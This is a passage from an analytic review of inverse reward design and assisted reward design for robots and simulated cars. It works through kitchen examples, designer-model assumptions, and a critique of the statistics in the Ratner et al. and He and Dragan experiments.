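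A robot that plans with the mean weights doesn't account for how uncertain they are. Suppose kitchen E has a route of length 5 past a person and a detour of length 8.5. With the mean p of 3.15, the first route totals 8.15, which is less than 8.5, so the robot goes past the person. A risk-averse planner instead judges each route by the worst of the plausible rewards. For the first route that is p = 4, which gives a total of 9, so this planner takes the detour. The detour is better by 0.5 if p is really 4, but worse by 1.5 if p is really 2.

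Hadfield-Menell and colleagues preferred risk-averse planning because a robot may encounter something that was absent from training, such as lava. In that case, the posterior for lava's weight keeps the same range as the prior. If that range is symmetric around zero, the mean is zero, and a robot that plans with the mean will drive straight through the lava. A risk-averse robot will avoid it, but, as they acknowledge, it would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason.

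The worst case also depends on what each route is compared with. If routes in kitchen E are scored relative to the one past the person, that route scores 0 whatever p is, while the detour scores 0.5 if p is 4 and −1.5 if p is 2. The detour now has the lower worst case, so the same rule sends the robot past the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points and found that the average features of the trajectories seen in training worked best. They also got better results when they took the worst case separately at each step rather than once for the whole trajectory.

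The main tests of inverse reward design used simulated grid worlds. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 5% lava. The researchers counted how many runs touched lava. Robots that used inverse reward design avoided it far more reliably than those that took the proxy literally, even when the designer had no lava feature and the robot received only a list of 50 sensor readings. These robots did worse when a classifier first sorted the readings into dirt, grass and target, because it sometimes labelled lava as the target. The researchers drew the proxies at random or fixed them in advance instead of asking people to design rewards, so the paper does not measure human effort.

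Later work has kept the idea of planning for several possible rewards. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of rewards that correlate well enough with the true one. This avoids modeling the designer, but somebody has to decide how strong a correlation to assume.

### What the theory predicts about effort

Independent design requires one point in each environment's feasible set, whereas joint design requires a single point that lies in all of them. With sliders from 0 to 4, half of all settings work in kitchen A and half work in kitchen B, but only an eighth work in both. A designer who set the sliders at random would need four tries on average to solve the kitchens separately and eight to solve them together, and each joint try would have to be checked in both kitchens. Real designers learn from their failures, so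 they would need fewer tries, but solving each kitchen separately should still be easier.

The advantage of independent design can disappear as environments are added. If a third kitchen is just like A, the independent designer needs two more random tries, while any joint solution already works there. Ratner and colleagues expected the work of independent design to grow in proportion to the number of environments. They expected joint design to get harder too, and had no clear prediction about which would do better. They predicted that independent design would help most when each environment contained only some of the features. If every feature is present everywhere, the designer has to balance all the weights each time. Their participants finished sooner and with less regret using independent design, although the size of the benefit depended on the environments.

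Easy environments also provide less evidence. If 90% of proxies produce the detour in kitchen A, seeing one that does makes v = 3 only 1.25 times as likely as v = 1. If 10% do, the ratio is 5.9. A designer who saves effort by working on easy kitchens can therefore end up with a vaguer posterior, so the choice of environments, which He and Dragan studied in 2021, affects quality as well as time.

Even a perfectly chosen proxy shows only which behaviour was best. Mindermann and colleagues give the example of Alice, who designs a reward for a flight-booking assistant. She would pay $3 more to avoid an overnight flight, but the best flight in training is a daytime one anyway, so she never sets a weight for that preference. They suggest asking designers to choose between a few rewards that all lead to imperfect behaviour, which shows how the second-best options compare.

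### How well the assumptions hold

Every result above depends on the model of the designer being roughly right. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) show that small errors in a model of human behaviour can, in contrived cases, produce arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Under conditions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. An approximate model may therefore be good enough, depending on the kind of error.

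Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that a designer's errors in different environments are unrelated. This is probably the weakest assumption in independent design, because the same person writes all the proxies. After finishing kitchen A, a designer will be tempted to leave the sliders where they are for the next one. Ten near-copies of A would make v = 3 about 22,000 times as likely as v = 1, even if the designer thought about only the first. Some habits also bias every proxy in the same direction. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) points out that designers often reward useful intermediate steps as well as the final goal, to speed up learning. If a designer does this in all ten kitchens, the posterior puts more probability on the same wrong reward.

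Proxies can also contradict each other. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, explain that when two sources conflict because a model is wrong, every candidate reward fits at least one of them badly. Multiplying the probabilities from the two sources then gives a tiny value for every candidate, and rescaling these values to add up to 1 can give a poor candidate a high probability. Their alternative, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, simulates behaviour under both rewards, mixes the trajectories in various proportions, and looks for rewards that would explain each mixture. Under their assumptions, acting on any of the resulting rewards is no worse than acting on the worse of the two originals. However, if both originals share a mistake, the method keeps it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025)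 addresses shared mistakes with a different kind of evidence. A person compares trajectories produced by the proxy with trajectories from a reference policy, and the method lowers the reward only where the proxy had set it too high.

The inference also needs a value for β, which nobody knows in ordinary work. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that setting it too high does more damage than setting it too low. To see why in the kitchen example, suppose the true weights are (3, 4), but the designer carelessly accepts the short route in A and gets B right. With β = 1, the posterior probability of the true weights is still 0.24. With β = 5, it falls below 0.01, and the robot becomes almost certain that v is 1. With β = 0.2, the evidence counts for so little that the mean v stays at about 2.2, and the robot takes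 the detour despite the mistake.

Ghosal and colleagues recommend estimating β by first asking people to work towards a known reward. In a study with seven people, this improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult to give, and did not worsen those inferred from comparisons, which were easy to give. They did not test written rewards, but a hidden-target experiment would provide the data for this. The estimate may not carry over to a harder task or a tired designer. A single β also fits some habits badly. In simulations, estimating it helped with short-sighted people but not with people who were too optimistic about what would happen.

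The formula also needs a list of the proxies the designer might have written. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that a robot that is wrong about a person's options can, in extreme cases, infer the opposite of what the person wants. *LESS is More* (2020) describes a related flaw in the formula, that adding near-copies of one option makes that option look more popular. With sliders, the range shown on the screen can have this effect. If the v slider ran to 20 instead of 4, 90% of its positions would produce the detour. The same choice of the detour by the designer would then favour v = 3 by 1.25 to 1 instead of 2.7 to 1.

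The features must also be able to express the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that if the software describes terrain by its colour values, probably no weighted sum of them comes close to what the designer wants. The posterior then spreads its probability over wrong rewards. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) found that a missing feature can look like slight carelessness by the person, so a poor fit may not reveal the problem. The proxy, however, can be simpler than the true reward. In simulations by Mindermann and colleagues, answers about weighted sums were enough to recover a true reward with hundreds of interactions between features.

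More recent methods look for features before anyone sets a weight. Shi and Knox guide a person through this step. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, have two language models discuss the task and propose a small set of features. Either approach may reduce the number of missing features, but neither can guarantee a complete list.

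Finally, the model assumes that the designer knows what each proxy makes the robot do. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, imagine a robot with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. A supervisor who confuses the switches will write a reward that leads to the unsafe state. Any reward that worked would look wrong to the supervisor, so no single true reward fits both the supervisor's beliefs about the robot and the real robot. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that inverse reward design can't be used in such cases, and that the robot should infer which outcomes the person expected.

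This objection has little force when the designer can watch a simulated arm after every change, because the confusion would show up on the first try. It matters much more when a try takes five days of training or could hurt someone. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had such tasks in mind, including insulin dosing and pandemic lockdowns. Their method never runs the robot or the policy while the reward is being written. Instead, a person chooses between imagined outcomes described by their feature totals, such as fewer critical cases under a strict lockdown or more under a looser one. The person doesn't need to understand how the agent works, but has to judge outcomes from a few numbers, and some of those outcomes may be impossible in practice. In their experiments, the choices came from a known reward or a language model, so it is still unknown how hard people would find them.

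## Controlled experiments in which the right reward is known

According to the theory, people should usually find it easier to write a separate reward for each environment than one reward for all of them. The theory doesn't predict how much time this saves or how well the robot behaves afterwards. Ratner and colleagues measured both in 2018, in two main experiments and three follow-ups with crowdworkers. All five used the hidden-target method described earlier.

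### Five maps

In the first experiment, a simulated agent had to cross a map of coloured squares. It could step to any of the eight neighbouring squares, and each of the five colours stood for a type of terrain with its own weight. Participants set the weights with sliders. The screen showed the path from the hidden reward and the path from their current weights, and they had to make the two paths match.

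Everyone worked on the same five maps in two ways, seeing one map at a time for independent design and all five at once for joint design. Ratner and colleagues picked maps that resembled a typical robotics job. Each map had a different mix of colours and none contained all five colours, just as a self-driving car won't meet every kind of weather and traffic on a single stretch of road.

The 30 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. All were in the United States and had an approval rating of at least 95% from earlier work. The researchers recorded the time for each method, the regret on 100 new maps and the average ease-of-use rating. The time chart that Ratner and colleagues published for this experiment stops at 800 seconds, so participants spent no more than about 13 minutes on either method on average.

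### A robot arm

The second experiment used a simulated seven-joint Jaco arm in rooms where a table, a vase and a person stood in different places. The 60 participants, again from Mechanical Turk, tuned the four weights described earlier to bring the arm's movement close to a displayed target.

The table gives the test results for both experiments. F compares the average difference between the two methods with how much that difference varies from person to person, and p is the probability of an F at least this large if the methods were equally good. Ratner and colleagues don't report effect sizes, but √(F/n), where n is the number of participants, gives the average difference divided by its standard deviation across people.

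| Measure | Grid world (30 people) | Effect size | Robot arm (60 people) | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | F = 4.61, p = .04 | 0.39 | F = 10.97, p < .01 | 0.43 |
| Regret, joint reward used as written | F = 10.32, p < .01 | 0.59 | F = 38.66, p < .0001 | 0.80 |
| Regret, joint reward put through the inference | F = 15.33, p < .001 | 0.71 | F = 54.68, p < .0001 | 0.95 |
| Ease of use | F = 33.63, p < .0001 | 1.06 | F = 40.76, p < .0001 | 0.82 |

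Every difference favours independent design. Averaged over the two experiments, it took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret.

The time saving is the least certain of these results. If the differences between people follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.4 means that about two in three people were faster with independent design. On the same assumption, about four in five had lower regret with independent design when using the arm. Times usually have a few very large values, so these are rough estimates.

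Participants' ratings favoured independent design more strongly than the time measurements did. In the grid world, the average rating rose from 2.35 to 5.49 on a scale from 1 to 7. Ratner and colleagues report an average increase of 84.6% over both experiments, but the grid-world increase alone is 134%, so the increase for the arm must have been much smaller. Percentages also mean little on this kind of scale. If the same answers had been numbered from 0 to 6, the grid-world increase would have been 233%.

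### Separating the writing from the inference

Independent design differs from ordinary practice in two ways, either of which could reduce regret. People write a separate reward for each environment, and the robot plans with weights that an algorithm inferred rather than weights a person chose. Ratner and colleagues therefore also apply the inference to each participant's joint reward, as described earlier, and call this augmented joint design. Because both methods then use inference, any remaining difference in regret comes from how people wrote their rewards.

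In the grid world, the inference reduced the regret of the joint rewards and took no extra time from the participants. An engineer who prefers to tune one reward for all environments could get this part of the benefit without working differently. But independent design still led to significantly less regret. The gap between the averages narrowed, yet the F value rose from 10.32 to 15.33, so the gap must have become more consistent from person to person, perhaps because the inference improved some of the worst joint rewards.

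In the theory, separate and joint rewards provide the same evidence whenever both produce the right behaviour in every training environment. The most likely explanation for the remaining gap is that many of the joint rewards didn't. Suppose a joint designer gives up at v = 3 and p = 2, which is right in kitchen A but sends the arm past the person in kitchen B. The mistake in B is then treated as evidence that the designer wanted that route. With the three candidate rewards from before and β = 1, the mean weights are about v = 2.8 and p = 2.5, and the arm still goes past the person. An independent designer can get kitchen B right with v = 1 and p = 2, even though those weights fail in kitchen A.

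Ratner and colleagues report regret only on new environments, so their results don't show how many joint designers failed to match a target. That count would have tested this explanation directly.

### Large and small feasible sets

The follow-ups returned to the grid world, where it was easier to control the difficulty of the task. Each had 80 participants, with 20 people for each set of maps. The first varied the size of each environment's feasible set, whose formal definition is:

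feasible set = {θ : d(ξ, ξ_θ) ≤ ε}

Here ξ is the target trajectory, ξ_θ is the trajectory the robot takes with weights θ, and d is the distance between them. The tolerance ε allows for small deviations in continuous movements like those of an arm. On a grid it is 0, so the two trajectories must match exactly.

Ratner and colleagues used four sets of five maps, combining large or small feasible sets with a large or small overlap, where the joint solutions lie. They found that:

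- people working independently spent less time on maps with larger feasible sets (F = 14.98, p < .0001);
- people working jointly seemed to spend less time when the overlap was larger, but this could easily be chance (F = 2.55, p = .11);
- across both methods together, a larger overlap did go with less time (F = 8.93, p < .01);
- independent design was still faster (F = 10.27, p < .01) and led to less regret (F = 19.66, p < .0001).

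Ratner and colleagues describe the second result as partial support for their prediction, which seems generous for a p of .11.

Small feasible sets took longer but led to lower regret (F = 38.69, p < .0001), and so did small overlaps (F = 8.1, p < .01). To see why, suppose the true v is 3 and kitchen F has three routes: one of length 4 that passes two vases, one of length 6.5 that passes one, and one of length 10 that passes none. Their true costs are 10, 9.5 and 10, so the designer wants the route past one vase. The robot takes it only if v is between 2.5 and 3.5, which is a quarter of a slider that runs from 0 to 4. In kitchen A, half of the slider works. Someone who moved the slider at random would need four tries on average in kitchen F and two in kitchen A.

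The extra work improves the result in kitchen D, where the short route past the vase has length 4 and the detour has length 7.5. The robot should take the short route, but it takes the detour if v is above 3.5. It makes this mistake with a quarter of the settings that work in kitchen A and none of those that work in kitchen F, because a harder environment rules out more of the wrong settings.

Independent design had significantly lower regret than joint design when the feasible sets were large (p < .0001). When they were small, the difference was smaller and not significant. Ratner and colleagues conclude that independent design works best when each environment is simple but a reward that works in all of them is hard to find. However, regret was highest on the maps where both the feasible sets and their overlap were large. An engineer who picks easy environments to suit independent design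 may therefore increase its advantage over joint design but get a worse reward than hard environments would have given.

In this follow-up, the researchers picked a single set of five maps at random for each of the four combinations. All 20 people in a group worked on the same maps, so a peculiarity of one map could look like an effect of feasible-set size. Several sets for each combination would have made this much less likely.

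### Features per map

The next follow-up varied how many of the five terrain types appeared on each map, from two to five. Ratner and colleagues expected little benefit from independent design when all five appeared, for the reason given earlier. They also expected little benefit when only two appeared, because the designer then sets only one ratio of weights, which is easy with either method.

The results mostly fit this prediction. Independent design tended to do better with three or four types per map, and the two methods did about equally well with two or five. The pattern was clearest in the ease-of-use ratings, where the differences were significant at three types (p < .0001) and four types (p < .02) after a correction for 28 comparisons.

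The differences in time and regret were no longer statistically significant after that correction. The correction was stricter than the question required, because two methods at four levels make eight groups and 28 possible pairs, and only four of those pairs compare the methods on the same kind of map. Ratner and colleagues also ran planned contrasts, which test only the comparisons that a prediction is about. They report that these supported a benefit in both time and regret, but don't give the numbers. The evidence that people preferred independent design on such maps is therefore stronger than the evidence that they worked faster or wrote better rewards.

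### Number of maps

The last follow-up used sets of three, five, seven and nine maps. The researchers started from the original five and removed or added maps at random, rejecting additions that would have made a set trivial to solve. Across the four set sizes, independent design led to lower regret (F = 9.68, p < .01) and better ease-of-use ratings (F = 20.65, p < .0001). Design took longer with more maps (F = 4.94, p < .01), but independent design was significantly faster only with five maps.

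Ratner and colleagues think this suggests that the method saves the most time with a moderate number of environments. That makes sense for three maps, because a joint designer has few to consider at once. The result for seven and nine is harder to explain, since adding maps should make joint design more difficult. Perhaps some of the added maps were so similar to earlier ones that they created extra work only for the independent designer.

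The peak at five maps may be partly luck. If the real time saving was as large as in the first experiment, a test with 20 people would have detected it less than half the time. Three non-significant results out of four are therefore unsurprising, even if the saving was the same for every number of maps. The researchers don't report a test of whether the saving changed with the number of maps.

### Smaller gains in the follow-ups

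In the follow-ups, independent design on average took 25.7% less time and led to 43.6% less regret than joint design. If joint design takes ten minutes, independent design would take just under five based on the main experiments, and about seven and a half based on the follow-ups. Regret under independent design was 30% of that under joint design in the main experiments and 56% in the follow-ups.

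The first experiment used conditions that turned out to be favourable, with five maps that each contained only some of the terrain types. The follow-ups covered a wider range, including cases that Ratner and colleagues expected to be bad for their method, so the follow-up averages are probably the better guide to what an engineer with an arbitrary set of environments would gain. But those averages come from a grid world, and no follow-up varied the arm task. The researchers also don't mention augmented joint design in the follow-ups, so some of the 43.6% may come from the inference and not from the way people worked.

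Ratner and colleagues wrote in one version of their abstract that independent design "outperforms" joint design, and in the version in the conference record that it "compares favorably with" joint design. The milder wording fits the follow-ups better.

Some of the reported statistics don't match the stated sample sizes. The degrees of freedom in an F test depend on the number of observations. The test of time against feasible-set size has 568 degrees of freedom, which would require 570 observations, or 114 people with five maps each, but the follow-up had 80 people. The test of joint design time against the size of the overlap has 113, which would require 115 people. The other tests of time and regret in the follow-ups have between 159 and 163, but 80 people with one joint and one independent result each provide 160 observations, which allow at most 158. The researchers may have added data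 from the first experiment, which would bring the total to 110 people. The results with very small p values would probably remain significant after a correction, but the borderline results are less trustworthy.

### Order and practice

In the follow-ups, as in the first grid-world experiment, independent design always came first, so practice may have helped joint design and fatigue may have hurt it.

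In the arm experiment, counterbalancing evened out fatigue but may have made independent design look faster than it is. People who did the joint task first already had one set of weights that worked in every room, and could enter it again for each room in the independent task. Those who did the independent task first had several sets of weights, possibly none of which worked in every room, so they may have had no such shortcut in the joint task. Comparing only the method each person used first, about 30 people against 30, would have avoided this problem, but Ratner and colleagues don't report that comparison.

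These problems affect different experiments. Fatigue can't explain the result for the arm, and the shortcut wasn't available in the grid world. Independent design did better in both experiments, so order alone probably doesn't explain its advantage.

### Conflicting wishes

Because participants could see the target, they didn't have to decide what they wanted. This may have helped independent design more than joint design. Every target came from the same hidden reward, so the participants' separate rewards all had to agree with it, and a joint solution was certain to exist.

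For a designer's real wishes, there may be no single reward that works in every environment. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that this can happen even when each environment has a suitable reward of its own. Suppose kitchen G has the same layout as kitchen A, but its vase is cheap plastic and the designer is happy for the arm to pass it. The reward has no feature for the vase's value. A joint designer will find that no v works in both kitchens and may realise that a feature is missing. An independent designer will write v = 3 for A and v = 1 for G, see the correct route in each, and get no sign of the missing feature.

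The inference must then combine two contradictory rewards. At β = 1, the detour in A favours v = 3 over v = 1 by 2.7 to 1, and the short route in G favours v = 1 by the same ratio. The two cancel, so the robot is left with its initial assumptions. It will also treat both vases the same way, which must be wrong for one of them.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues discuss a similar conflict, in which an assistant has to book a flight for Alice. The options are $1 for 9 hours, $2 for 5 hours, $6 for 2 hours and $9 for 1 hour. Alice has said that she wants the shortest flight, which gives weights of −1 for cost and −9 for time, but she has usually bought cheaper ones, which gives −9 and −1. An assistant that planned with the average of these weights would book the $2 flight without asking, although that flight is not the best under either set. Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that the assistant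 should treat all four flights as possible choices and check with Alice first. Ratner and colleagues plan with average weights, so their robot would not detect that it should ask.

### Ready-made features and computing time

The participants also didn't have to choose any features. They had four or five sliders and knew that some setting would produce the target. An engineer often discovers halfway through that a feature is missing. He and Dragan describe how independent design could handle this. The algorithm repeats the inference over all the rewards written so far with an extra weight, so the designer doesn't have to rewrite them. A joint designer would have to check the new feature in every environment. This difference might make independent design more useful in practice than in the experiments, but nobody has measured it.

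The participants were crowdworkers, whereas Ratner and colleagues want to reduce engineers' effort. An engineer who can predict how changing one weight will affect behavior in several environments may have less trouble with joint design to begin with.

The recorded times cover only the participants' work, not the inference. Reusing stored trajectories saves some planning, but *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) recommends also adding each candidate true reward to the sample of proxies. This requires a new planning run for each candidate in each environment, or 50,000 runs for 10,000 candidates and five environments. The fast arm planner described earlier would finish these in less than four minutes, but if each run meant training a policy for 15 minutes, they would take about 17 months on one machine.

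Ratner and colleagues suggest that their method suits robots for which planning or testing is slow, because the designer needs fewer tries. This is convincing when testing on a real robot is the slow part, since the inference can run entirely in simulation. When planning is slow, the method eliminates a few of the designer's planning runs but adds thousands of its own. Similarly, He and Dragan call it intractable to train a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning at every step of the inference.

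### Later work

Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments with people. The closest successor is by He and Dragan, whose software accepts either joint or independent rewards. They cite the 2018 result as a reason to expect less work for the designer. They used simulated designers to compare ways of choosing environments under both methods, but did not compare the two methods in their study with human experts.

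They were working on a problem that Ratner and colleagues had left open: how to choose a few useful environments from a very large collection. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) takes up the same problem for robots that learn from demonstrations. It includes a control much like augmented joint design. It also tests environments drawn at random, to separate the benefit of choosing environments well from the benefit of having several.

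In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), 11 reinforcement learning practitioners also tuned reward weights towards somebody else's goal, in this case a given expert's preferences for a simulated moon lander. But the experiment compared kinds of feedback, and each participant wrote a single reward.

Other recent experiments keep the known true reward but don't ask people to write one. In *CRED* (2026), participants chose between two robot trajectories, six times per task, and an algorithm inferred the reward weights from their choices. The true reward for a tabletop task penalised the arm 20 times as much for passing over electronics as for passing over fruit. For a navigation task, the researchers told participants that the robot could cross grass but that such routes might use more energy. Such instructions leave people more freedom than a displayed target does, but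 they also make errors harder to interpret, because someone who sincerely gives energy less weight than the researchers did will look like someone who made a mistake.

*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) reports a larger study of 101 people in which a robot also learned preferences from its users. The researchers calculated regret after every round and added up how much it fell during each participant's own rounds. This let them see quality improve as people put in more work, whereas the 2018 experiments scored only the finished rewards.

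The 2026 study also uses a stricter measure of regret. Ratner and colleagues calculated the regret of acting on the mean weights, while the 2026 study averages the regret of acting on each reward that still has some probability. After the two correct proxies for kitchens A and B, the mean weights gave the right route in both, so their regret was zero. But (3, 2), which fails in B, and (1, 2), which fails in A, each still had a probability of 0.21, and each failure has a regret of 1. The regret in each kitchen is therefore 0.21 by the 2026 measure, and it reaches zero only when every reward that gives a wrong route has zero probability.

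## Simulated designers, and experts with no known right answer

Ratner and colleagues chose the maps and rooms that their participants worked on. In practice, designers have to find their own test situations, and they often discover the important ones only after settling on a reward. In 2021, He and Dragan tried to help designers find these situations earlier with Assisted Reward Design, in which software proposes the next situation for the designer to consider. They tested it with simulated designers, whose true reward the researchers had chosen, and with human experts, whose true rewards nobody knew.

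The task was to make a simulated car merge into the leftmost lane of a three-lane highway with two other cars driving at constant speed and two traffic cones on the road. Varying the initial positions of the cars and cones gives about 274,000 scenes to test during development. A designer who watched each one for ten seconds would need about 760 hours, and would have to start again after every change to the reward.

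### Choosing the next scene

The software represents its uncertainty with 500 possible true rewards. Each round has four steps:

1. The designer writes a reward that works in the current scene or scenes.
2. The software weights each of the 500 rewards by how well it explains what the designer wrote, using the model of the designer described earlier. It then draws a new set of 500 in proportion to those weights.
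3. It picks 64 scenes at random and estimates how much the designer's next reward would reveal in each of them.
4. It shows the designer the scene with the highest estimate, and the designer revises the reward.

The estimate in step 3 is the expected information gain:

information gain = entropy now − average entropy after the designer's next reward

Entropy measures uncertainty. It equals −Σ P log₂ P, where P is the probability of each possible reward. It is 0 when one reward is certain and 1 bit when two are equally likely.

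After the two correct proxies for kitchens A and B, the three candidates for (v, p) had probabilities 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, which gives an entropy of about 1.4 bits. The table shows the route each candidate favours in three other kitchens, and the information gain if the designer makes no mistakes.

| Kitchen | (3, 4), 0.58 | (3, 2), 0.21 | (1, 2), 0.21 | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | past the person | past the person | past the person | 0 |
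| D | past the vase | past the vase | past the vase | 0 |
| E | detour | past the person | past the person | 0.98 bits |

In C and D, every candidate favours the same route, so the designer's answer would provide no information. In E, an answer that produces the detour would leave only (3, 4). The other answer, with probability 0.42, would leave two equally likely candidates and an entropy of 1 bit. The average entropy afterwards is therefore 0.42 bits, and the gain is 0.98 bits.

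Kitchen E is also a scene where the robot may make a mistake, because the mean weights send it past the person, which is wrong if the true p is 4. The method favours scenes in which plausible rewards imply different behaviour, so at least one of those rewards must be wrong there. It doesn't search for failures directly, and it can still miss one that none of the candidates predicts. If the true p is above 5, the robot also goes wrong in kitchen C, but no candidate has a p that high, so the software has no basis for proposing C.

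He and Dragan simplify the computation to keep it manageable. The software plans only one round ahead, and they assume that the designer's next reward will be exactly the true one. In joint design, they also treat each revised reward as fresh evidence about every scene so far. By the fourth round, the first scene has counted four times, which probably makes the software's estimate of what the designer wants there too certain.

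Each proposal requires planning with 500 rewards in 64 scenes, or 32,000 plans. The planner computes about 158 plans per second in large batches, and a proposal takes four minutes. Computing the plans one at a time, at 2.57 per second, would take three and a half hours. A random draw of 64 scenes can also miss rare failures. If one scene in a thousand exposes a certain fault, the chance of drawing such a scene is about 6% in one round and 44% over nine.

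### A simulated designer

The simulated designer was a program that drew its proxies at random from the designer model. The true reward was a weighted sum of six features: deviation from the target speed, steering and acceleration effort, position relative to the target lane, closeness to other cars, closeness to cones, and distance outside the fences.

He and Dragan compared their method with choosing scenes at random and with choosing the hardest-looking ones. They measured difficulty by adding up 1/distance for all cars and cones, so a car 2 units away and a cone 4 units away contribute 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. All three methods started from the same scene and ran for nine rounds. The researchers then computed regret in 500 deployment scenes, where the other cars tend to start closer. Because a crowded road limits how much reward any car can earn, they used relative regret:

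relative regret = (best reward − reward obtained) / (best reward − worst reward)

All three quantities are calculated with the true reward, and the result ranges from 0 to 1. The information-gain method led to lower regret than either alternative in both joint and independent design (p < .05). The main text mentions six random starting scenes and the appendix mentions five random seeds, so the comparison used few starting points either way.

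A second measure tested how well each proposed scene exposed the faults of the current reward, by dividing the regret in that scene by the average regret in deployment. The information-gain scenes had the highest ratios. In one of them, the car crashed on a fairly empty road that the difficulty measure would have ranked as easy. The difficulty measure tended to propose similar crowded scenes repeatedly, and He and Dragan think earlier revisions had already fixed the problems in them.

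The simulated designer follows the same formula as the inference but with a much lower β, which makes the test less circular than it might seem. The designer's β was 0.1 divided by the number of scenes, while the inference used a β of 1, so the designer chose much more randomly than the inference assumed. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it, so the method's success here is encouraging.

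The division by the number of scenes was included because, without it, the program's rewards came very close to the true reward after a few scenes. In the formula, a bad proxy loses reward in every scene, so the simulated designer becomes more accurate as scenes are added. The 2018 crowdworkers, by contrast, wrote worse rewards when they had to handle all the maps at once.

In other respects, the test was easy. The true reward used the same six features as the proxies. The deployment scenes contained the same kinds of objects as the development scenes, so nothing in them was as new as lava, and the cars' positions varied less. He and Dragan acknowledge that their method works best when the development scenes include everything the car will meet.

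### What a simulation can't measure

Combining five starting scenes, nine rounds, three methods and both ways of designing gives 270 rewards. A program can write them all without practice or order effects, and the researchers can calculate the regret of each one exactly. Any difference between the methods must then come from the choice of scenes or from chance. It would be very hard to arrange this with human designers.

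However, the program produces each reward in a single draw. It doesn't move sliders, misread scenes or tire in later rounds as a person might, so the experiment doesn't measure a designer's time. The number of rounds is a poor substitute, since a method could halve it and still take longer if its scenes were harder to fix.

*CRED* tested a competing method that did well with simulated users but worse with real ones. This method showed users random movements in randomly altered scenes. In simulations of a navigation task with ten users, each with a different true reward, it was the only method using random scenes that *CRED* did not outperform. With 25 real participants, its median correlation with the true reward in that task was 0.57, against 0.78 for *CRED*. Participants also found its movements harder to compare, giving it a median ease rating of 4.5 out of 7, against 6 for *CRED*. Its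 movements didn't have to reach the goal, which made the evidence from simulated users more varied but confused real people. Real participants also answered fewer questions than the simulated users, which may explain part of the change.

### Fourteen experts

In a 2020 workshop version of the work, He and Dragan were their own test subjects, designing rewards without knowing which method had chosen each scene. For the 2021 study, they recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution and ran the sessions over Zoom. The experts had to make the car drive the way they personally preferred.

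The experts worked for four rounds at a time, with three methods, in counterbalanced order, and three random seeds. He and Dragan give "a total of 36" reward designs, which equals 4 × 3 × 3. This is probably the number per expert, which would make 504 designs from only 14 people, but the paper doesn't say so. If 36 were the total for the whole study, there would be only nine sequences of four rounds, too few for each expert to have one. At five minutes per design, 36 designs would have taken each expert three hours, plus any waiting for proposals.

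Rewards written with the information-gain method caused the fewest violations of behaviour checks in the deployment scenes. He and Dragan don't report a significance test for this comparison, although they do for the simulations.

The experts also rated how their rewards drove the car in each proposed scene, and the researchers combined these ratings into a score for how far the scene exposed a failure. Their description of the scoring presumably contains a mistake, because they write that a lower score means better driving but use the inverse of the score to identify failures, which would count good driving as failure. They report that the information-gain method found clearer failures than the difficulty measure. This is stronger evidence than it first appears, because each method's scenes tested rewards that the experts had revised using that method. The rewards revised with the information-gain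 method broke fewer checks overall, but the scenes chosen for them still revealed more bad driving.

Because the number of rounds was fixed, the abstract's statement that the method improves driving "more quickly" can only refer to quality per round. Measured in minutes, the method starts at a disadvantage, because a proposal takes four minutes to compute and a random scene takes almost no time. In those four minutes, an expert could look at 12 random scenes for 20 seconds each and pick the one with the worst driving. The experiment didn't compare the method with this alternative.

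### Violations in place of regret

The seven checks detect driving too fast, driving too slowly, accelerating or steering too hard, hitting another car, hitting an obstacle, leaving the road, and entering the wrong lane while merging. The software applies each check at all ten time steps of the trajectory and adds up the failures.

This count needs no true reward, and a computer can produce it for any number of scenes. But it can rank two drives in an order that hardly anyone would accept. A car that is slightly too fast for all ten steps scores 10, which is worse than the score of 1 for a car that hits another car in a single step. Counting collisions separately would have been more informative than giving only a total.

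The checks also apply one standard to 14 people who were told to follow their own preferences. An expert who likes brisk acceleration could write a reward function that has zero regret but fails the comfort check. Even someone who normally dislikes hard braking will want it when there is an accident ahead, as He and Dragan point out.

Bad driving can also pass every check, as tailgating does. He and Dragan show several proposed scenes that the experts rated as the clearest failures. The car passed every check in all of them, though in three it narrowly avoided a collision. Fewer violations are therefore reasonable evidence of better driving, but the size of the difference in violations is a poor guide to the size of the difference in regret.

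Engineers in industry commonly search for scenes in which a car fails such checks. He and Dragan argue that this search would miss the near-collisions, which seems right, but they didn't compare it with their method. It would have been a stronger baseline than random or crowded scenes, especially since the study used the same checks to score the results.

*Test-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Scenario-Based Testing* (Fischer, Werling and colleagues, 2024) used tests like these to set the weights. Each test has a margin f, such as the distance to the car ahead minus the required distance, and the car passes if f is at least 0. The algorithm searches for weights that maximize the sum of log(1 / (1 + e⁻ᶠ)) over the tests. Failing by 3 adds −3.05 to this sum, passing by 3 adds −0.05, and passing by 10 adds almost nothing, so a wide margin on one test does little to make up for failing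 another.

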